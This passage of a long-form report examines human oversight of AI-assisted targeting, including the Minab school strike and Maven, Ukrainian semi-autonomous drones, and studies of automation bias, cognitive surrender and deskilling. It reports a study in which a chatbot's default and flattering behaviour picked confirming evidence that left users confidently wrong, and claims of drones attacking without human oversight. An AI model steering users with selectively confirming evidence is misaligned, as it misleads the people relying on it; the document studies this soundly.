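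The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. By 2017 it seems to have had its own walls and entrances, and a 2018 satellite picture showed brightly painted walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main intelligence database, which continued to list the site as military. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) takes these details from a Bloomberg investigation, which drew on officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review. No specialist in civilian harm looked at the site before the strike. Central Command's civilian harm team had shrunk from ten people to one, as Zhang (2026) reported in July in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*.

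Officials' accounts of AI's role in the strike changed over the year. In March they told The New York Times (2026) that outdated data had probably caused it and that new technology was unlikely to be responsible. Albergotti's sources also blamed people. In September, however, Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon's investigators counted overreliance on AI among the causes. Staff had used Maven to build and vet target lists in minutes instead of hours. Some at Central Command had expected the software to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not flag the school.

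Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) says Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site. Pentagon officials insist that Maven does not independently select targets. Bloomberg's report and the officials' claim could both be true, because software can recommend a site that a person then selects.

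The accounts from March and September are also compatible. People made the original mistake when they entered the site in the database and failed to correct the entry. If the September account is right, other people then showed a form of automation bias by assuming that software would catch such a mistake, although its maker says this was never the company's job. Lost skill does not seem to explain the strike, since an analyst had read the pictures correctly in 2019. The Pentagon needed a way to get that analyst's note to the people planning the attack.

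Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because comparing old and new satellite pictures, or even searching the internet, could have revealed the school. Reuters found it in Iranian business listings. Albergotti may well be right about what AI could do, but the military was already using Maven and nobody had set it up to make such checks. Since the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is civilian, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which also relies on Bloomberg. It still cannot correct the main database, so somebody has to act on the warning and change the record.

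In September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, writes that the mission rejected the idea that the missiles were meant for the base next door and concluded that the Americans had aimed at the school building. This fits the reported Pentagon findings, because a force may aim at a school because its database lists the building as something else. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that, according to one person familiar with the strike, the building was an approved target and the military had identified it as a factory.

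Several people probably judged the Minab site at different times, and any of them could have stopped the strike by showing that it was a school. Military experts told Albergotti that a known school would have come off the target list. The reviewers may have had a day or more in total, though Maven had cut some of the work to minutes. But they were working from an old record and had little reason to doubt it unless they compared satellite pictures.

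On 23 October David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said he believed a human had made the final decision. He is probably right, and nobody has seriously suggested that Maven launched the missiles. But his statement does not show what the person who decided knew about the building. The Pentagon had not yet published its findings when he spoke.

### Drones in Ukraine that finish the attack alone

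In Ukraine, software often takes over only after a person has chosen the target. A small attack drone sends video to its pilot by radio, but jamming often cuts the link in the last few hundred metres, as do hills and buildings when the drone flies low. Ukrainian forces therefore use drones that can complete the attack alone. The pilot finds a vehicle, marks it on the screen and confirms. The software then tracks that part of the image and steers the drone into the vehicle, even if the link is lost. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated in 2025 that such software raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent.

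The pilot judges the target from live video, which may be blurred, and sometimes a commander watches the same feed. The pilot may have between a few seconds and several minutes to decide, depending on the battery and the enemy's jamming. The pilot can refuse to attack at any point before the handover. After that, the pilot can call off the attack only if the drone has a cancel function and the radio link still works.

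The pilot therefore has to decide beforehand that the object is a lawful target, that the attack would not cause disproportionate harm to civilians nearby, and that neither judgement is likely to change in the remaining seconds. Assuming no change is usually reasonable for a tank in a field, but much less safe for a soldier, who may surrender in that time. The software can also lose track of a vehicle in smoke and start tracking the one beside it.

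The Pentagon's directive would class both such a drone and the weapon in the house example as semi-autonomous, even though the drone's pilot has looked at the target and the officer in the house example has looked mainly at a label.

Ihor Matviyuk directs Aero Center, a Ukrainian company that builds semi-autonomous drones and deploys them at the front. Matviyuk, who had no inside knowledge of the Minab strike, told Military Times that it was almost certainly an attack on coordinates somebody had supplied, and that the main problem was how close the military site was to the school, not the AI. A missile that flies to coordinates hits whatever is there, however old the information is, whereas the pilot of a semi-autonomous drone with a camera can still notice a playground before handing over control.

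Some drones may need no pilot to choose the target. The Saker Scout, a Ukrainian drone, can recognise 64 types of Russian military equipment. In October 2023 its developers told *New Scientist* that it had already carried out attacks without human oversight, on a small scale. No independent investigation appears to have confirmed this. If the claim is true, the people who sent the drone chose an area and the types of equipment it could attack but did not judge each vehicle, so nobody could have rejected the target if the software mistook a tractor for an armoured carrier.

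## Why do people defer to machine advice?

Automation bias can lead people to accept a machine's proposal when it is wrong, even though they are free to reject it. Psychologists call this an error of commission, one of two kinds of error that the bias causes. In 2003, two accidents with American Patriot air-defence missiles killed three people. According to Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, the causes included faults in the system's automatic tracking and identification, and an established practice of leaving the system on its automatic settings.

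An error of omission happens when people fail to act because the machine gave no alert. The strike on the school in Minab would be an example if, as Bloomberg reported, some staff expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence. Errors of omission are probably harder to catch because the screen shows nothing to disagree with.

### Ten seconds to identify an aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person completed ten rounds, with 7 or 10 seconds in each to look at a partly hidden aircraft. They answered, and in most rounds they then received a suggestion from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The experimenters chose at random whether the suggestion was right and whether to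 describe the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

Overall, people changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. With AI advice, the rate depended on what Horowitz and Kahn call AI background, a score that combines knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it. People with the lowest scores switched about 20 per cent of the time, those with middling scores 25 per cent and those with the highest scores 16 per cent. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it. Switching peaked near the average score, so the typical adult in the sample was among the most easily swayed.

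The fall at the top is harder to interpret because Horowitz and Kahn measured how often people switched, not how often they switched to a wrong answer, and a stubborn person would also switch less. Also, only 25 of some 9,000 people answered both questions testing their knowledge of AI correctly. There is some evidence that background in AI helps. Among people who had done badly in practice, those with more background used the algorithm's advice accurately nearly 70 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for those with less.

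People's confidence in their own ability also mattered. Those who got every practice aircraft wrong changed their answers on AI advice over 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those with a perfect score. It is reasonable for less skilled people to defer more, but it means the people least able to spot the AI's errors are also the most likely to accept them.

### Cognitive surrender

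People defer far more when they can ask a chatbot before answering. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people puzzles with a wrong answer that seems obvious. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Some participants could consult ChatGPT, which had hidden instructions to give the correct answer to some puzzles and the obvious-seeming wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation.

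In the first experiment, people with access to the chatbot consulted it on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93 per cent of its correct answers and 80 per cent of its wrong ones. People without the chatbot solved 46 per cent of the puzzles. Those with access solved 71 per cent when the chatbot was right and 32 per cent when it was wrong.

The figure of 80 per cent overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given the obvious wrong answer anyway. When the chatbot gave wrong answers, access to it lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points. If those wrong answers affected only people who opened the chatbot, they turned about 27 in every 100 of those people's answers from right to wrong. Overall, people with access did slightly better than people without it, averaging 51 per cent, although the chatbot was wrong about half the time. However, average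 accuracy is a poor guide for targeting, because wrongly approving a strike can be much worse than wrongly refusing one.

Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", meaning people adopt an AI's answer as their own with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from using a calculator, where a person hands over one step and keeps thinking about the rest. But they recorded only people's answers and did not measure how much thought went into them. ChatGPT usually solves such puzzles, and participants had no reason to suspect hidden instructions. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be sensible, so "surrender" may be too strong for some participants.

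In the experiments, people with access to the chatbot were more confident in their answers (77 on a scale of 100, against 65 without it), and their confidence did not fall significantly when they received more wrong answers. Defense One reported that users relied on the AI even when they knew it was wrong, but the experiments don't show this, and it seems more likely that users didn't notice the errors.

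The second experiment tested time pressure by giving some people 30 seconds per puzzle. They consulted the chatbot about as often as people with unlimited time and followed a similar share of its wrong answers (72 per cent, against 75), but their own reasoning suffered. People who rarely or never used the chatbot solved 52 per cent of the puzzles without time pressure and 34 per cent with it. Regular users who received wrong answers solved 20 per cent without it and 12 per cent with it. Part of the drop came from people running out of time, which counted as a wrong answer. Still, the result suggests that deadlines do harm mainly by making people less able to check a machine's advice, rather than by making them trust it more.

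In a third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20 per cent in the control group. Some of the deference must therefore have come from a lack of effort or warning, since people of similar ability could catch more of the errors. The experiment can't separate these causes, because the feedback also revealed that the chatbot was unreliable. Even with payment and feedback, people followed more than half of its wrong answers.

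### A system that is usually right

A targeting system has to be fairly accurate to stay in service, but people become worse at catching mistakes when a system makes few of them. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied.

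A likely reason is that checking takes effort and rarely finds an error. Someone who reviews 50 targets a day will come across five errors on average if 10 per cent of the targets are wrong, but only one every two days if 1 per cent are. When a reviewer has found nothing for a few weeks, careful checking can seem like a waste of time, both to the reviewer and to whoever wants the targets approved.

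That impression may be correct on average, but the error rate isn't constant. Software that has worked for months may start to fail when the fighting moves to another city or the enemy begins to use civilian lorries. The reviewer's months of experience then encourage them to trust it more than they should.

### An illustration: careful and hurried reviewers

In an invented example, software nominates 1,000 targets, and 10 per cent of them are wrong. A careful reviewer rejects 60 per cent of the wrong targets and mistakenly rejects 5 per cent of the right ones. A hurried reviewer rejects 10 per cent of the wrong targets and 1 per cent of the right ones.

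| | Careful reviewer | Hurried reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong targets approved (of 100) | 40 | 90 |
| Right targets approved (of 900) | 855 | 891 |
| All targets approved | 895 | 981 |
| Share of approved targets that are wrong | 4.5% | 9.2% |

The general formula is:

share wrong = w(1 − r) ÷ [w(1 − r) + (1 − w)(1 − s)]

Here *w* is the share of nominations that are wrong, *r* is the share of wrong nominations that the reviewer rejects, and *s* is the share of right nominations that the reviewer rejects. For the careful reviewer, the formula gives 0.1 × 0.4 ÷ (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.95), or about 4.5 per cent.

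If *r* and *s* are equal, the share of wrong targets stays at 10 per cent however many nominations the reviewer rejects. Review reduces that share only if the reviewer can tell wrong targets from right ones. The hurried reviewer rejects 19 nominations, which might look like real oversight in a report, but nine of those were right, and the share of wrong targets hardly changes. The careful reviewer also rejects 45 legitimate targets, one of which might have been a rocket launcher about to fire.

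Better software can reduce the percentage of wrong targets approved, even with a hurried reviewer. If 2 per cent of nominations were wrong, the hurried reviewer would approve wrong targets in 1.8 per cent of nominations, a lower rate than the careful reviewer's with the worse software. But if the armed force used the time it saved to process 10,000 nominations, the hurried reviewer would approve 180 wrong targets, compared with the careful reviewer's 40.

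People disagree about how rushed real reviewers are. Kahn and colleagues, citing the *Washington Post*, think early reports that reviews in Gaza lasted only seconds were probably wrong.

### When reviewers think alike

A second careful reviewer who worked independently would miss 40 per cent of the 40 wrong targets that got past the first, leaving 16. If both reviewers always made the same mistakes, all 40 would remain.

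Reviewers who use the same language model may become more alike. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026), in *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, argue that such models reproduce common patterns of language and reasoning more than rare ones. People then adopt these patterns, and their writing becomes training data for later models. In one study they cite, it was harder to infer writers' politics, personality or age from their writing after language models had polished it. Grimmett, in *AI may be making us think and write more alike*, an article from their university, reports that, according to the same research, individuals often produce more ideas with a language model, but groups that use one produce fewer and less creative ideas than groups that pool their own.

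The work is an opinion article by three researchers at the University of Southern California, with funding from the Air Force Office of Scientific Research, and it reviews other people's experiments. Defense One described it as an Air Force Research Laboratory paper. Dehghani told Defense One that the models' step-by-step style could discourage experienced analysts from following a gut feeling about a rare exception. That is a plausible prediction rather than a finding. Sourati and colleagues accept that some uniformity helps people coordinate, which is presumably why armies have standard formats for their reports.

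### Options that never reach the screen

Even independent reviewers can judge only what they see. War on the Rocks (2026), a US magazine on defence, describes a "triage trap", in which the software filters out the alternatives and presents a commander with a single "best" target. In ordinary automation bias, the commander still sees several plausible targets but gives too much weight to the one the software recommends.

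The way software frames a question can have a similar effect. When officers are asked to approve a strike on a target labelled "rocket launcher, 87 per cent", the label may prompt them to consider whether 87 is high enough, whereas "rocket launcher or lorry" would prompt them to look at the picture. Ranked lists can also shape judgement, because an officer who sees only the top ten of 200 candidates can reject any of them but can't notice that the eleventh was more urgent.

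Chatbots can narrow the choice in a less obvious way, by picking evidence that fits what the user already thinks. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) tested this at Princeton with 557 people. They showed participants the numbers 2, 4, 6 and asked them to work out the rule behind them. In each of three rounds, participants told a chatbot their guess, said how likely it was to be right, and received another set of numbers that obeyed the rule.

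The rule was that all three numbers are even. Many people first guess a narrower rule, such as "goes up by two". A chatbot that replies with 8, 10, 12 seems to confirm that guess, while a reply of 2, 8, 14 would have refuted it.

Batista and Griffiths varied how the chatbot chose its examples. When it used random even numbers, 29.5 per cent of people found the rule, and average confidence fell by 57 points out of 100 between the first and last rounds. With the chatbot's default behaviour, only 5.9 per cent found the rule, and confidence rose by 5 points. When the chatbot was told to be enthusiastic and make people feel clever, 11.8 per cent found the rule, which was no worse than the default. People therefore probably failed mainly because they never saw an example that contradicted them, rather than because of flattery.

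Batista and Griffiths also show mathematically that this can mislead a perfectly rational person. In a simplified case, a warehouse is equally likely to hold weapons or food. Lorries come at night 80 per cent of the time if it holds weapons and 20 per cent of the time if it holds food. An analyst who learns that lorries came at night should become 80 per cent sure that it holds weapons, and one who learns that none came should become 20 per cent sure.

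Now suppose that a chatbot picks its evidence to match the analyst's guess. If the guess is weapons, the chatbot mentions night lorries 80 per cent of the time, whatever the warehouse holds. Analysts who guess weapons end up 68 per cent sure of weapons on average (0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 20), and by the same reasoning those who guess food end up 32 per cent sure of weapons. If half of them make each guess, the average is still 50 per cent, so the analysts have learned nothing as a group, but each has probably become more confident in their guess. With more rounds, an analyst who sticks to one guess approaches certainty even if it is wrong, whereas unbiased evidence would lead the same analyst towards the truth.

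The mistake here is to assume that the chatbot's evidence is a fair sample. An intelligence officer might make the same mistake after asking for reports that support a suspicion and receiving six. The number puzzle was abstract, took about five minutes and had no serious stakes, so the size of the effect in real intelligence work is unknown. But the mechanism does not depend on the stakes, and it can affect careful people too.

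People can also keep following a machine's way of sorting cases after they stop using the machine. In one experiment in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its mistakes after the experimenters took it away. They also applied the bias to ambiguous cases, as if they had learned a wrong rule from the AI.

### Why people also reject good advice

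People also reject correct machine advice, a tendency called algorithm aversion. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

Sometimes the right choice is not to intervene. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of takeoffs from an aircraft carrier. The US Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during the catapult launch, because the computer sets the angle better and a pilot's correction makes a crash more likely.

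In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested both tendencies in future officers by giving the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had been to university. The comparison covered the easier rounds in which the algorithm contradicted a person's first answer. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of these cases, against 9.0 per cent for the comparison group. But cadets rejected right advice in 44.4 per cent of the cases, almost the same as the comparison group's 45.1 per cent.

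These percentages cover both correct and incorrect advice. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at incorrect advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, cadets followed it 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent. Together, the figures imply that the algorithm was right in about half the cases where it contradicted participants, and that both groups rejected more than four-fifths of this correct advice. Participants in this experiment ignored good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice.

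Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI made the cadets harder to mislead, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were also better at the task, identifying 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly compared with 52 per cent for the public, although adjusting for this did not remove the difference in how easily the two groups were misled. The public had taken the test in 2022, when fewer people had used a chatbot. The cadets' result rests on only 20 errors, all of them errors of commission because the design could not detect errors of omission. Experienced targeting officers in a real operation might behave differently from students earning a small course bonus.

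The cadets seem to have been reluctant to change their minds at all. They changed their answers about as often for a human analyst as for an algorithm, so "algorithm aversion" may not be the right name for what they did. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested. Giving more weight to a well-tested adviser would be sensible in real life, but in the experiment the description had no connection with whether the advice was right.

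In other studies, people do seem to hold machines to a stricter standard. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes an experiment in which participants were less willing to approve a strike based on information from a decision-support system than on information from human intelligence officers. The gap was widest when many civilians were likely to be harmed, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no automation bias, but caution that this is a single study. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of a military dilemma, participants often doubted that a robot adviser could understand morality, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer".

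People's stated views of machines may not predict how they behave. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) had people tell enemy fighters from civilians in a simulation with a robot adviser. Participants reversed their identifications when the robot disagreed, even though its disagreement was random and therefore contained no information.

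Some conditions recur across experiments, though no single experiment explains when people defer to machine advice and when they resist it. People defer more when they trust AI in general, doubt their own ability and believe somebody has tested the system. They seem to resist more when the question is openly moral or many civilians are at risk, at least if the machine gives little detail.

Whether people see the machine's advice before or after forming their own answer may matter most. In the aircraft experiments, people answered first and then received a bare suggestion. Young members of the public followed about 18 per cent of the wrong suggestions. In the Wharton experiment, people could ask the chatbot before answering, and those who did followed 80 per cent of its wrong answers. The tasks were very different, and people who chose to ask may have had no answer of their own, so the order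 can't explain the whole difference. But an officer whose screen already shows a label and a score is in a situation closer to the Wharton experiment.

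## Do people lose skills when AI does the work?

Someone who defers to a machine may still be able to do the task alone, but years of relying on the machine may weaken that ability. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gave the classic argument for expecting this loss. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about industrial plants in which computers ran the process and human operators stepped in when something went wrong.

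Engineers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to people. The operator then has to check that the machine is working and take over if it isn't. Both jobs need skills that operators used to get from running the plant by hand. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly, with a few well-timed actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may perform like a beginner. Operators also usually have to take over when the process is already going wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation.

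Bainbridge thought the same was true of thinking skills. People can quickly recall only what they use often, and they build up working knowledge by acting and seeing the result, which classroom teaching can't replace. They also need to know what the process is currently doing, and someone who has to take over suddenly doesn't. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process.

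Bainbridge reported a worry that automated plants were "riding on" the skills of operators who had once done the work by hand, and that the next generation would not have those skills. The most reliable systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators would get the least practice. Bainbridge based this mostly on reasoning, with support from a few studies. Researchers have since measured some of these effects in cockpits, clinics, offices and schools.

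### Pilots who can fly but lose track of the flight

In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments, kept them from flying for four months and then tested them. The pilots could still scan the dials and handle the controls, but they had become much worse at remembering procedures, doing mental calculations and picturing where the aircraft was.

Airline pilots, though, still supervise the computers that fly for them, and that might be enough to maintain their skills. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested this by having 16 working Boeing 747 pilots, with an average of almost 18,000 flying hours, fly a simulator with different systems switched off.

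The 16 pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact. With both the autopilot and the display that shows pilots how to steer switched off, they strayed off course on one of 48 assignments during the arrival and missed their altitude on five. Only two said they ever practised this way.

The pilots studied by Casner and colleagues did much worse when they had to navigate by radio beacons, without the flight computer and its map. All but one could tune the equipment, so they had not forgotten how it worked. But seven misjudged the point where a pilot who can't land must climb away, and most of those seven were off by at least three nautical miles or flew well to one side of it. Three descended below the minimum permitted altitude, and six then flew the wrong heading. Only one pilot made none of the errors the researchers counted.

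The experimenters also secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument failures, and then made some instruments fail. Nearly every pilot noticed that something was wrong, but working out what it was proved harder. When one altimeter began to lag, the five pilots who did not check it against the others all left their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading became false, 15 of the 16 pilots slowed down enough to set off the warning that the aircraft was about to stall, and eight set it off at least four times.

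These results fit Bainbridge's argument but don't prove it. Nobody had tested the pilots before they began to rely on automation, and there was no comparison group who had flown without it. Some of those tested may never have been good at diagnosing faults. Pilots who had practised dealing with puzzling instruments did no better than the others, perhaps because airline training covers only a few familiar failures.

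Casner and colleagues think pilots' skills depend partly on how they use their spare attention. They asked pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, and mind-wandering accounted for about 30 per cent of the variation in errors. Pilots who don't follow the computer's work may lose a skill that more attentive pilots keep. Another possible explanation is that inattentive pilots simply make more mistakes.

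### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The best-known evidence about AI comes from colonoscopy. A doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspicious spots on the video. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. After that, the date of each colonoscopy determined whether the software was used.

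One study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4 per cent) and in 145 of 648 afterwards (22.4 per cent). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After adjustment for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 per cent lower.

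The study's obvious weakness is that it compared different patients at different times. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a review of AI's effects on human judgement, collects the published objections. The two groups differed in ways that affect detection, nobody recorded how long the doctors spent looking while they withdrew the camera, and the number of adenomas per examination did not fall significantly. The last objection is weaker than it sounds, because that number fell by about a fifth, much like the main result, and narrowly missed statistical significance. A stronger objection is that doctors found as many advanced adenomas (the growths most likely to become cancer) as before, about six per 100 examinations.

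A change in workload may matter more than any of this. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity for patients on their waiting lists. They carried out 1,382 examinations in the second period, up from 795 in the first. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and the additional patients may have differed from the earlier ones. Even with the AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of patients, a lower rate than without it a few months earlier. After adjustment this difference could be due to chance, but it suggests that something besides lost skill lowered the detection rate.

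It would also be surprising if these doctors had lost a fifth of their ability in three months, since they had an average of almost 28 years' experience and still did nearly half of their examinations without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who get used to such support become less motivated and less focused when it is off. If so, the doctors still had the skill but had stopped making full use of it.

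A Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the patients in whom a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
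|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while it was on. After Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients, these doctors' results once the AI was off were about the same as before they had used it, so using it had neither improved nor weakened their skills. The AI made no clear difference to the experienced doctors' results at any stage.

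The Norwegian study has a better design than the Polish one because it planned the comparison in advance and tested doctors after taking the AI away for good. But it had no control group, and three of the less experienced doctors did 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase. The margin of error for the experienced doctors also includes a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the Polish one. Both results could be right, because the Norwegian measure excludes very small polyps and the Polish doctors may have missed mainly small growths.

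*Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review of new ways to detect the disease, calls the evidence on deskilling inconsistent, which seems fair. Some loss of skill is plausible, but the Polish figure of six percentage points is a poor estimate of how much doctors lose by using AI.

### Learning to program with an assistant

For newcomers, the concern is whether they will acquire skills in the first place. In an Anthropic trial, Shen and Tamkin (*How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, 2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks that required a software library they had never used. Half could ask an AI assistant that was able to write the complete solution. All the programmers then took a quiz without AI.

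The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27. That is about 15 percentage points, although Shen and Tamkin give it as 17 per cent. In its summary, Anthropic put the averages at 50 per cent with AI and 67 per cent without. The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some people spent a long time writing questions to the assistant. The gap was widest in debugging, or finding out why code fails. People without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to solve them alone.

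How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the users into six groups:

| Use of the assistant | People | Minutes | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
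| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

People who asked the assistant only about concepts did about as well as those without AI, and took two and a half minutes longer than those who had it write everything. But the groups were tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant, so the more curious programmers may have asked better questions and might have scored well anyway.

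The group without AI scored higher on average at every level of experience, and more than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years. But the quiz came straight after a task of at most 35 minutes, which participants were told to finish as fast as they could, so it didn't measure how well somebody would know the library after using it with AI for a year.

### Two kinds of tutor

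*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani and colleagues, describes the largest school trial, which took place in Turkey in autumn 2023 with nearly 1,000 pupils. They reviewed mathematics in four 90-minute sessions, which covered about 15 per cent of the term's curriculum, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. One group had only notes and textbooks. Another also had an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4. The remaining pupils had a version with input from teachers, which gave hints and was designed not to give the answer.

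During practice, pupils with the ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better than those without AI, and pupils with the tutor did 127 per cent better. When they later worked without AI, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than those who had practised without AI, while pupils who had used the tutor largely avoided this harm.

Compared with pupils who used a textbook, pupils who used the tutor did more than twice as well in practice but about the same afterwards. Anyone who judged the pupils by their practice scores would have ranked the groups wrongly. An employer who sees only what staff produce with AI can misjudge their skills in the same way.

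### What fifteen minutes with AI can do

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three trials with 1,222 adults in total. Some participants worked on a series of problems with an assistant based on GPT-5, and the others worked without it. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems to do alone.

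In the first trial, on fractions, people who had been given AI for the earlier problems solved 57 per cent of the last three, compared with 74 per cent for those who had not. They also skipped 20 per cent of them, compared with 11 per cent. But the comparison was unfair because Liu and colleagues had excluded people who solved too few of the earlier problems, and weak participants with AI could avoid exclusion by asking it for help. The exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only six of the 191 with it.

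The second trial corrected this by testing everyone beforehand, and the gap shrank to 71 versus 77 per cent. The difference in skipping was no longer significant. In the third trial, on reading comprehension, the scores were 76 and 89 per cent.

In the second trial, the 61 per cent of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers did worst, solving 65 per cent of the final problems. People who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent, about the same as the group without AI, and those who had ignored the assistant solved 89 per cent. Because people again chose how to use the assistant, these gaps may partly reflect differences between the people themselves.

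People are unlikely to have forgotten how to do fractions in a quarter of an hour. Those without AI had just practised on a dozen similar problems, while those who asked the AI for answers had not. Some may also have lost patience when the AI was taken away, especially since their pay did not depend on being right. Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how long a task should take. They tested people immediately, so their results don't show whether the effect lasted until the next day.

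*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar pattern with logic puzzles. Participants asked the AI for help more often when asking cost less, and those who asked did worse after the AI was removed. However, the experimenters set only the price, and participants chose whether to ask, so those who asked may have done worse because they were weaker solvers who needed more help.

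Longer studies are rare. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), a paper on checking claims with AI, describes one that ran for several weeks. People judged claims more accurately with AI's help, but their accuracy before getting help did not detectably improve from one session to the next. Their accuracy on new claims straight after using the AI fell over the weeks. Liu and colleagues also cite a 2025 trial by Barcaui in which undergraduates who had used AI for coursework showed a lasting loss of performance.

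### When practice with AI makes people better

Some trials have found learning gains. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* tested 274 people on mathematics. Those who received hints written by ChatGPT improved by 17 per cent, compared with less than 2 per cent for those who received no help. The difference between the gains from ChatGPT's hints and those from human tutors' hints was not statistically significant.

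The gain was even larger when the roles were reversed. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial in which 968 people practised responding to others with empathy while an AI assessed and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most of the measures, which would move a typical participant from the middle of the group to about the top sixth. Using the AI meant more practice because the person did the task and the AI commented.

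There is also weak evidence of a gain in medicine. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, reviewed the records of six doctors and found that those who had trained with AI later performed better on quality measures. Because the group was so small and the doctors were not assigned at random, the difference could easily come from the doctors themselves or their teachers.

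AI often leaves people's own abilities largely unchanged. Shen and Tamkin cite a study in which consultants without technical training used AI for data science. The consultants' new abilities disappeared when they lost access to the AI, so the study called it an "exoskeleton". This is a loss only if someone expected them to learn data science by doing the work.

### How fast skills fade, and who loses most

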